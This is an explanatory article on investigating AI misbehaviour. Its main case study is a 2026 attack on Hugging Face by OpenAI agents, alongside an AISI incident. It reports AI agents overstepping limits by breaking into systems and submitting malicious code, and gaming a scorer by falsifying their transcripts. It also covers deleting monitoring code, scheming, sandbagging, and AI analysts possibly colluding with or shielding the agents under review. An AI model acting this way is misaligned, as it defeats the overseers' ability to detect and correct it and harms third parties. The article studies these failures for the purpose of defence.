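# Investigating AI misbehaviour when the model under investigation or the AI analysts may sabotage the inquiry

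## What an investigation must establish, and who may work against it

When an AI system does something harmful or deceptive, its developer needs to know what it did and why. Researchers have started to call the inquiry that follows *model forensics*. As in a criminal case, investigators collect records, run tests and try to work out which of several explanations is true. Unlike in most technical inquiries, the system under investigation may lie or sabotage the tests, and so may the AI systems that investigators use to review more evidence than people could read.

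*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, starts with a case in which an AI company finds that one of its models has deleted the code that monitors the model's actions. The model may have been trying to speed up a slow system and thought the monitor was unnecessary, or it may have wanted to avoid being watched. The deletion looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company needs protection that takes much more effort to put in place.

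The model in this case works as an *agent*, which is one or more language models with software that lets them run commands, edit files and go online. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* compares this arrangement to an Iron Man suit. Without the software, a language model only produces text. A *transcript* records the agent's inputs, its reasoning, its actions and the results of those actions. The reasoning is called the *chain of thought*, which is text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Interpretability researchers build tools that try to read from those numbers what the model represents, including things it never writes down.

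An inquiry usually starts with the chain of thought, because it suggests explanations that investigators would not have thought of themselves. They must then establish how far they can trust it. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and several universities instructed 13 reasoning models to alter their chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words. The models rarely succeeded, with rates between 0.1% and about 15.4%. The newest OpenAI model the article mentions is GPT-5.2, and later models may be better at this. Even a model that cannot change how it words its reasoning may leave things out of it.

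### Misalignment or mistake

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses two terms from earlier work for the two explanations of the deleted monitor. A bad action is *misalignment* if the AI system knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the harm. An agent could wipe a company's records by mistake, while skipping a five-minute check would be misalignment if the agent knew the user wanted it done.

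*Scheming* is narrower than misalignment. A scheming model pursues goals that its developer or user does not want and hides this from them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measures scheming by counting "covert actions", which it defines as the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. An agent that knowingly breaks an instruction and says so in its report is misaligned in the sense above, but not scheming. In the monitoring case, then, evidence that the model knew it was overstepping would not by itself show that it had a hidden aim.

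Investigators cannot infer either fact from the act alone, since many motives are compatible with the same behaviour. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from this premise and provides six environments where investigators can practise on agents that behave in concerning ways. Asking the model does not settle the matter either. *Why did my model do that?*, a post from the same line of research, examined a scenario in which the model Kimi K2.5 often blew the whistle over a funding email. The model endorsed many motives at once in its justifications. The investigators then used counterfactual re-runs, running the model again from the same situation with one feature changed. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect on the model's behaviour, although ethics was not the motive it cited most.

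Even with such tests, people can disagree about the verdict. The same post attributed *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance on a test) in two models entirely to ambiguous instructions. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* objected that, in earlier and more detailed experiments on one of them, OpenAI's o3, following instructions or pleasing an imagined grader did not seem to fully explain the behaviour. Published cases of alarming behaviour have mostly turned out to have benign explanations, so initial scepticism about a charge of misalignment is reasonable. But it also means an inquiry needs a lot of evidence to get a true charge accepted.

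Some people doubt that "knew" means anything here. The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes language models as sophisticated statistical pattern-matchers without human-like understanding or intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* grants part of this, because one circuit in a model might drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. It responds by treating a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain what the model does across many situations. A motivation in this sense would not support much moral blame, but it is enough for the company with the deleted monitor, which mainly needs to predict whether the model will go around the filter.

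### The questions an inquiry should answer

On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems for catastrophic risks, published a proposal titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, uses "propensity" to mean what a model will try to do, which can differ from what it can do. METR's proposal came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

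METR's questions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports them, fall under two headings. One is the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change over the course of the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people?
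- Did different instances of the model collude, that is, act together to mislead people?
- Would the agent have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances?

Investigators should also look for the root cause. They should ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, reinforced the misconduct. They should also ask whether the misconduct appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause.

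These questions call for different evidence. A complete transcript can show whether an agent planned a break-in from the start or drifted into it after hours of trying its assigned task. METR also wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, because a transcript cannot show what the agent would have done under other conditions. To trace causes, METR asks for interviews with staff and permission to run classifiers over the training data, which could reveal how often similar incidents happened during training. Ablation tests go further by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner.

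Before turning to METR's questions, an investigation must establish whether an AI system caused the event at all and, if so, what triggered it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits Schneider and Breitinger with framing this as a forensic problem. The answer is not always obvious. At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

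Some commentators disagree that an investigation should centre on motive. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that an inquiry should ask what level of authorisation the agent had and whether the harm occurred at that level. Users approve individual commands, it argues, but harm builds up in outcomes that nobody approved. A critic quoted by Scientific American on recent hacking incidents goes further: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, talk of rogue AI draws attention away from the people who gave capable agents the tools. But Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded in the same Scientific American article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful.

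Investigators can answer the authorisation question from permissions and logs, without a theory of what the model knows, and the answer points to the humans responsible. But the company whose monitor was deleted would still not know whether the model was confused or deliberately evading its controls. That matters for the fix, because tighter permissions will stop a confused model but may not stop one that is looking for a way around them.

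### Who can sabotage the inquiry

*Sabotage of the inquiry* is a deliberate act by a model that makes investigators reach a false or weaker conclusion. A weaker conclusion may be enough for a guilty model because observers start out sceptical of misalignment claims, so it can keep a benign explanation plausible without convincing anyone of its innocence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that competent misaligned models will act where they have plausible deniability.

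An engineer investigating an ordinary software fault does not have to worry about sabotage. A buggy program may behave better when a debugger is attached, but never on purpose, and the debugger has no stake in the result. The engineer can also often reproduce the failure by giving the program the same input. This is harder with AI agents, even when they are not sabotaging the inquiry, because their decisions are nondeterministic. According to earlier forensic work summarised in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, this nondeterminism fundamentally limits how well anyone can reconstruct an incident.

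An inquiry into a human insider is a closer comparison. OpenAI compares scheming to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. If he is good at it, he looks from outside like an honest and unusually effective trader. Punishment may only teach him to be more careful, and training against scheming may do the same to a model. People investigating a model have some advantages over the trader's auditors. For example, if the records are good enough, they can roughly recreate the situation the model was in and change one detail to see what it does differently. But what they know about human motives may not apply to a model, and the AI analysts helping them may be copies of the model under investigation.

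To sabotage an inquiry, a single model must know of it or at least expect it, have an opportunity to affect the evidence, and have a motive. These conditions resemble the scheme of means, motive and opportunity in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether agents inside AI companies could run without human knowledge or permission. If several models would have to mislead investigators together, they must also coordinate in some way. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the model's position.

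**The suspect model** can anticipate an inquiry and, while it is acting, tamper with any records it can reach. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports from METR's assessment that an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result. The suspect can also obstruct the inquiry later, when investigators question or test it. In an Apollo Research test described in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, o3 used a tool it had agreed not to use. When a simulated system administrator questioned it, o3 invented another explanation for its success.

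A model in a later test may know nothing of the original incident unless the investigators tell it. It can still distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI edited its models' chains of thought, and the models took more covert actions when it removed reasoning about being tested and fewer when it inserted such reasoning. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model behaves well outside tests, although the finding does not prove that the models were trying to deceive an examiner.

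Hobbhahn described a general motive for deception in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that a party that knows its goals differ from yours may pretend to share them until it has what it wants. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) lists three conditions for scheming: a goal to pursue, awareness of the situation, and the ability to conclude that deception serves the goal. A model can meet these conditions without an accomplice, but its planning may give it away. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic defeated monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately had they also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation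 by the company, and expected this to become less certain within months.

**Another copy of the suspect may be working as an analyst.** An *AI analyst* is a model or agent that investigators use to read logs, run tests or interpret activations. It knows about the inquiry from its instructions, and it can influence the findings because it chooses which passages people see and how to describe them. If the suspect acted from a lasting disposition, the copy probably shares it, and the two can work toward the same end without communicating, though a different prompt can bring out different behaviour in the same model. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lying but were not confident that they would have detected it.

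**A different model working as an analyst** has the same knowledge and opportunity as the copy, but no automatic motive. To sabotage the inquiry, it would need a goal of its own that the truth would hurt, or an inclination to protect other AI systems. Coordination is also harder. If investigators compare its report with those of other analysts, all of them have to leave out the same facts or tell compatible false stories. However, how different the model is from the suspect is a matter of degree. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader of METR's Hugging Face report objected to using even a direct predecessor of the suspect as an analyst, because it is likely to have similar priors.

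### Error, bias and sabotage

An analyst can also produce a false report without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose an AI analyst reads the transcript in which the agent deleted the monitor, and writes that the agent removed a redundant module to save time. The same sentence could result from error, bias or sabotage. The analyst may have made an error by confusing two files with similar names. It may have adopted the agent's view after reading page after page in which the agent calls the module redundant, which is a bias if the analyst leans towards the agent's account in case after case. Or it may have sabotaged the inquiry by writing the sentence even though it recognised that the agent wanted to escape monitoring.

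Bias is the best documented of these so far. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the AI analysis in the Hugging Face inquiry was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was reading. He said the dominant problem was that "it was very credulous". An analyst this credulous helps a misbehaving model about as much as one that deliberately colludes with it.

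The right response to a wrong report depends on whether the cause was random error, bias or sabotage. A second reading by the same model may catch a random error, but will tend to repeat a biased judgement. Investigators can measure bias by giving the analyst cases whose true answers they already know. A saboteur might recognise such a case and answer it honestly, so a good score is weaker evidence against sabotage than against bias. To distinguish bias from sabotage, investigators have to establish whether the analyst knew that what it wrote was false, which is the same question they were asking about the suspect. They can discard a bad report without answering it, but they need an answer before they give the same analyst another transcript.

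## The Hugging Face investigation of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three researchers into its offices to study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI safety nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three had to decide how far to trust AI analysts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail where those analysts went wrong.

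### The incident

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into this way. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main unsanctioned message board.

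Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days on joint projects to get past the imaginary check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, mainly because agents hoped to find files there that would show how the scorer worked.

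About 700 agents joined the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The misconduct began before that week and continued after it. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's own investigation traced notes between agents back to training runs in May. After 13 July, agents compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the notes from training or the later compromises.

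### Six days at OpenAI

The agreement, reached on 29 July, set seven questions. Six followed METR's earlier proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement left out some of the hardest questions in METR's proposal, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. It also allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information from the published report.

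The Indian Express reports that the team could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice as they raised questions about the data. It supplied more transcripts and computing capacity as the inquiry went on.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available | Limit on AI analysis (tokens per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
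| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators and OpenAI traced a sample of board messages to the agents that wrote them, they found that this selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts from that week in which an agent had used the main board. The investigators judged that the agents in this larger set accounted for nearly all the traffic on the main board.

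The team's understanding of the attack changed a great deal as the data improved. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls initially assuming that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had spawned several others. For the first two visits, the team thought that "PHASEONE", which they kept seeing on the board, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Greenblatt wrote on X that the team reached a decent understanding of many of these matters only on the final day. If the inquiry had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered, the team could have described the attack but would have missed much of how it was organised.

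The investigators never got access to the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the access that METR had proposed, the investigators could not carry out counterfactual re-runs on this model. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but for evidence of the model's motives they had to rely mainly on what its agents had written at the time.

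### Why copies of a suspect read the logs

The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model on which the investigators built their AI analysts.

The investigators needed some AI help because there was so much text to read. Many transcripts were several million tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed more than thirty working years to read all 1,300. No single AI analyst could read them all either, so the investigators' agents often managed large trees of other agents, each of which read a small part.

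OpenAI gave the team free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also let the team use the model without the safety filters that normally block requests about hacking. The filters had hindered the work at first because the logs were full of hacking, and even a trustworthy model would have analysed the logs poorly with them on. The investigators describe removing the filters as crucial.

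There were reasons for caution about GPT-5.6 Sol besides its part in the attack. The model cheated on some of the test tasks when METR (2026) evaluated it in June, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Although cheating on a test is different from lying to an investigator, a model can also appear to have read a long log properly when it hasn't, and its user may be unable to tell.

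The analysts did much of their work in what the investigators call *sweeps*. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps of all the transcripts, each to find one kind of behaviour, such as trying to deceive people or trying to warn them. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections short enough to take in at once. It listed the entries that seemed to match, explained what was happening in each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, investigated some transcripts further, and wrote up its conclusions. The three investigators read as much of the write-ups as they could and tried to check the most important claims against the evidence. They also read many board messages and parts of transcripts themselves.

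This process produced some of the best-known findings, including the figure of about 700 attackers, which came from a sweep. To find out why agents joined, the investigators had analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts marked 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators did not have time to inspect those labels in detail, and they warn that some may be wrong.

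### Errors the investigators caught

Wijk and colleagues consider their reliance on these analysts a limitation for three reasons. The most ordinary is that the analysts made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an analyst to search the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

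The missing data is the more troubling error, because a figure that leaves out part of the data looks much like a complete one, and readers have no particular reason to check the source. An analyst that invents a difference between two datasets has at least made a claim that someone can look up.

Greenblatt found the AI analysts' output often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He told The Indian Express that because no single AI could read all the data, each might form an incorrect impression and pass it on to the team. He also called the AIs "a little bit sloppy". The agents used a private vocabulary, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag in a way that they thought the scorer would punish. According to Wijk, these code words often caused errors in the AI analysis, and the team only became comfortable with the language themselves by the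 end of the inquiry.

Rewriting the analysts' instructions helped somewhat, but the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody tested this by giving people the same work. The claim is plausible for the two worst examples, since a person plotting a chart would probably notice that much of the data was missing, and would have little reason to imagine differences between datasets. But people also get tired and skim, and the work could take them years.

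### Analysts that took the agents' side

The investigators also worried that their own impressions had been influenced by the analysts' biases, including the credulity that Wijk described to reporters. In their clearest example, one of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft pull request (a proposed code change) to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave it an innocuous description to make it look routine. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered its account substantially misleading.

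They then had another analyst review the case, and it leaned further in the agent's favour, suggesting that the original write-up might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. It reasoned that the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack, and that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. Semafor compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. If the investigators had treated the second review as an independent check, they would have ended up further from the truth than with the first one alone.

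The same credulity can make agents look more capable than they were. Agents on the board wrote about owners, deadlines and vetoes, and an analyst that takes this language at face value will describe a well-run organisation. Sometimes that description would be fair. One agent dropped a plan to email a stranger after another vetoed it. But in another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much only distracted them.

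Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes a dispute between those who see the incident as an early outbreak of machine civilisation and security sceptics who see badly isolated software and exposed credentials. Neither side can settle the matter by reading the whole record, so both depend on summaries. The analysts may have understated the agents' dishonesty and overstated their teamwork, so readers cannot correct for the bias just by assuming that everything was worse than the summaries suggest.

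### Whether the analysts lied

The remaining worry was that GPT-5.6 Sol might have deliberately misled the investigators. It had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be out of bounds, and Wijk and colleagues thought that reading the transcripts might prompt it to think about colluding with other agents. They noticed no lie, but doubted they would have detected one. In the case of the pull request, they say they have no specific evidence that either analyst deliberately played down the agent's deception.

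The investigators found no lie by the AI analysts, but this is only partly reassuring. They tried to check the analysts' claims against the underlying transcripts, which works well for catching misdescribed passages but poorly for catching omitted ones. Excerpts were also hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, so the investigators had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent.

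The finding most vulnerable to a lying analyst was that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. According to the sweeps, agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans. An analyst that wanted to protect the agents would have reported the same thing. The investigators point out that the finding depends on the analyst's honesty. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression, which gave the finding some support from outside the investigators' own analysis. OpenAI was still scanning the transcripts for severe deception with dedicated monitoring systems, and had so far found nothing notable.

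Greenblatt wrote that the team had no strong reason to believe the AI analysts would try to sabotage the inquiry. The errors the team caught mostly fit with this. An analyst trying to protect the agents would gain nothing obvious by inventing differences between two datasets. The mild description of the pull request is harder to interpret, because it favoured the agent and could have come from credulity or intent. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt thinks investigators probably will have reason to fear sabotage in future.

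### The falsified records

Some of the agents had also altered the records the analysts were working from. In at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7% of the set, some of the recorded commands or results were false. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about half, but they used looser criteria and counted some other forms of tampering.

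In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts always aimed to trick the automated scorer and do not seem to have had a later human inquiry in mind. But the investigators were reading the same transcripts that the agents were trying to falsify, so an agent that set out to cheat a test could damage the evidence without thinking about investigators.

All the false records the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word returned a different one, and the agent then remarked in its chain of thought that the trial had worked. The agents did not tamper with their chains of thought, and a search for plans to do so found no evidence of any. The investigators do not know why the agents left them alone, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them too. One possible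 explanation they offer is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so these agents may have learned to disregard what a scorer would see there. The intact chains of thought gave the investigators a second source to compare with the altered records.

The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. A sweep for deception during the second visit missed the falsification entirely. The investigators found it on the third visit, while following up that earlier work, and then ran a new sweep aimed at tampering. That sweep also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators think this is mostly because the tampering was complex and hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow, though gaps in the transcripts may also have hidden some of it.

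The investigators looked for subtle or extensive falsifications and found none. They argue that the tests they saw were far less sophisticated than tampering that could erase its own traces, so if agents had got that far, there should also be cases of intermediate severity. This argument is reasonable, particularly because the agents shared their advances on the board, where they left a trail. But the classifier overlooked some of the crude tests, so it could more easily have overlooked intermediate cases. The investigators accept that they cannot rule out having missed some. They also have no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

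### What AI help made possible, and what it cost

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar inquiry in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. This is hard to dispute for an inquiry into the whole incident. Reading a small sample by hand would have given them a better understanding of those few agents, but the most important facts were spread across hundreds of transcripts. If 96 of 1,300 transcripts contained false records, someone who read ten at random would have had a 46% chance of seeing none. They would also have struggled to see that one agent was directing work across much of the board.

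Even with AI help, human attention was still in short supply. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The three investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the sweeps on large joint projects and team structures. OpenAI's tenfold increase in the rate limit sped up the analysis of the transcripts, but not the investigators' reading of the results.

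Sloan argues in *Digital pantograph* that investigators lose something by delegating their reading even to honest analysts, because a language model answers the questions it is given, while reading the documents yourself also gives you new questions. The falsified records partly support his argument, since a sweep for deception missed them until someone asked specifically about tampering. But the investigators did arrive at that question, and AI analysts did most of the follow-up work in this inquiry. Delegated reading can therefore raise new questions, but perhaps too late, as in this case it did so only on the last visit.

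Using AI analysts reduces the reliability of some findings more than others. The investigators say that many agents knew the attack was outside their assignment, and they can quote agents acknowledging it. A person can check those quotations, whoever found them. The count of 700 attackers depends more on the analysts, but a moderate number of wrong labels would not change the overall account. Claims that something rarely or never happened are much more vulnerable, because they require the analysts to have looked everywhere and reported what they saw. For example, the sweep for agents that thought of alerting humans returned ten hits, of which the investigators considered only three to six genuine. They could rule out false alarms by reading them, but had no comparable way to find cases the sweep had missed.

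Greenblatt thinks the team mapped out the overall story and understood the agents' reasoning fairly well on some important topics. He also thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI helps people understand them. This incident was not easy to understand, even though the analysts were about as capable as the agents, and the agents reasoned in ordinary language and were mostly not much more capable than humans. Greenblatt expects larger incidents in future, with agents whose reasoning may take place almost entirely in their activations.

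## Securing the records and keeping the suspect model out of the inquiry

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack began work more than two weeks after it ended, so they depended on what OpenAI had kept. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board and copied the main one only after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held it. OpenAI had also locked away the model that ran most of the attackers. This limited what the inquiry could establish.

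Whoever discovers an incident has to act within hours. They first need to stop the suspect model, or at least cut it off from anything it could damage. They then need to copy the records and preserve the model and the environment it ran in, so that investigators can rerun the incident. The investigators also need a place to plan their tests where the suspect model cannot read them.

### Stopping the model

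On the morning of 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI was using the machine to test how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the response. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They declared a security incident and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

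Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

AISI contained the problem quickly once it knew about it, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The timeline of the most serious case in AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), covers 34.5 hours. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring and depended on the agent's use of Tor, so an agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (2026) concludes that the company's production safeguards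 would have detected that incident as unsafe.

Terminating a run does not remove what the agent has left behind. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model in a separate test found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Agents on the Hugging Face message board also wrote scripts that could post messages after their own runs had ended. Isolation therefore has to cover accounts, keys and scripts as well as the model. Investigators should copy the accounts, keys and scripts before deleting them because they are evidence.

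### Stopping at once or watching for longer

Security teams face the same choice with human intruders. AusCERT's *Collecting Electronic Evidence After a System Compromise* (2022) describes two options: disconnect the machine and collect evidence, or leave it online and monitor the intruder. An intruder who notices the monitoring may destroy evidence. But disconnecting too soon may leave investigators with too little evidence, or trigger a "dead man's switch", a program that wipes the evidence when the machine goes offline.

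The Hugging Face case shows the drawbacks of both letting agents run and having them stop. An OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. But all eleven agents that the AI analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that these agents probably never submitted their answers, and nobody knows whether their plans for cheating would have worked.

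Investigators have the strongest reason to stop an agent at once when it can reach people outside the test. AISI's agent was sending strangers malicious files and using false identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, and getting more evidence about its motives would not have justified letting it continue. Letting an agent run under observation is easier to justify if it is in a sealed environment and investigators still need to find out which other agents are involved.

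Investigators also have a middle course if the agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind AISI used. They can suspend the machine, which freezes its programs and preserves its memory. A dead man's switch inside it cannot run until someone resumes the machine, although one on another computer still could. If investigators can later restart a copy of the machine in isolation, they lose less by stopping the agent early than they would by stopping a human intruder early.

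### Copying the records and preserving the model

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), better known as RFC 3227, gives the standard advice on investigating a compromised computer. Investigators should collect evidence before analysing it, starting the collection with whatever will disappear soonest. They should record memory and the list of running programs before temporary files, then the disk, and then logs kept on other machines. They should make an exact copy of the storage, do their analysis on a second copy, and document who handled the evidence and when. A checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, lets them check later whether the copy has changed, but not whether the original was accurate.

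An AI agent's short-lived evidence includes any programs still running in its container, the closed-off workspace where it runs commands. Some of the tampering in the Hugging Face incident took place in background programs, and a list of them might have made the tampering easier to spot. Containers also sometimes reset to an earlier state, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

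Repairs can destroy evidence as well. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software repository in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh installation. This was a sensible security measure, but it wiped the messages that agents had left there. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. If OpenAI had kept a copy of the old repository, the investigators could have checked this themselves.

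*If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that rerunning an incident requires at least the transcript and snapshots of the file system. Investigators also need the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and settings. Even then, websites the agent used may have changed since the incident. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the original sites' responses, but the simulation may differ from the real sites in ways that affect the suspect model's behaviour.

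Preserving the model is of little use if nobody can run it. By 28 July, OpenAI had locked away the main model involved in the attack (OpenAI, 2026). This reduces the risk of another incident and allows later re-runs if someone can still unlock the model, but it prevented the outside investigators from doing their own. OpenAI could have let a few named investigators run the model on isolated machines, which would have made re-runs possible while limiting the risk of another incident.

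### Keeping the inquiry's plans out of reach

A model that knows how investigators will examine it can prepare. Many of the Hugging Face agents became interested in falsifying their transcripts because of a mistaken guess about the scorer. An accurate plan of the inquiry would be much more useful than such a guess to a model that wanted to defeat the inquiry.

Unless the developer trains it further, a model usually carries nothing from one run to the next except what it can read. Investigators can therefore keep much of the inquiry from it by controlling what it can access. This is hard in an AI company, where the suspect may also be the coding assistant that employees use every day, with access to their documents and messages. Axios reports that the agents at OpenAI had also accessed credentials for several internal systems. Investigators should work from new accounts, on systems the agents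 never reached, and avoid giving any assistant that runs on the suspect model access to their files.

AISI closed this route by disabling internal access to its most capable models, but that also removed the tools that could have helped most with reading the logs. Publishing an inquiry's methods raises a similar problem, because later models may train on the report. Keeping the methods secret would avoid this but would also prevent other organisations from learning how to respond, which is partly why AISI published its account.

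### Which records the suspect could change

Brezinski and Killalea warn investigators not to trust the programs on a compromised machine. An intruder may, for example, have replaced the program that lists files with one that omits some. Investigators should bring their own tools on media that the intruder cannot alter. Even these tools may give incomplete results if the intruder has modified the core of the operating system.

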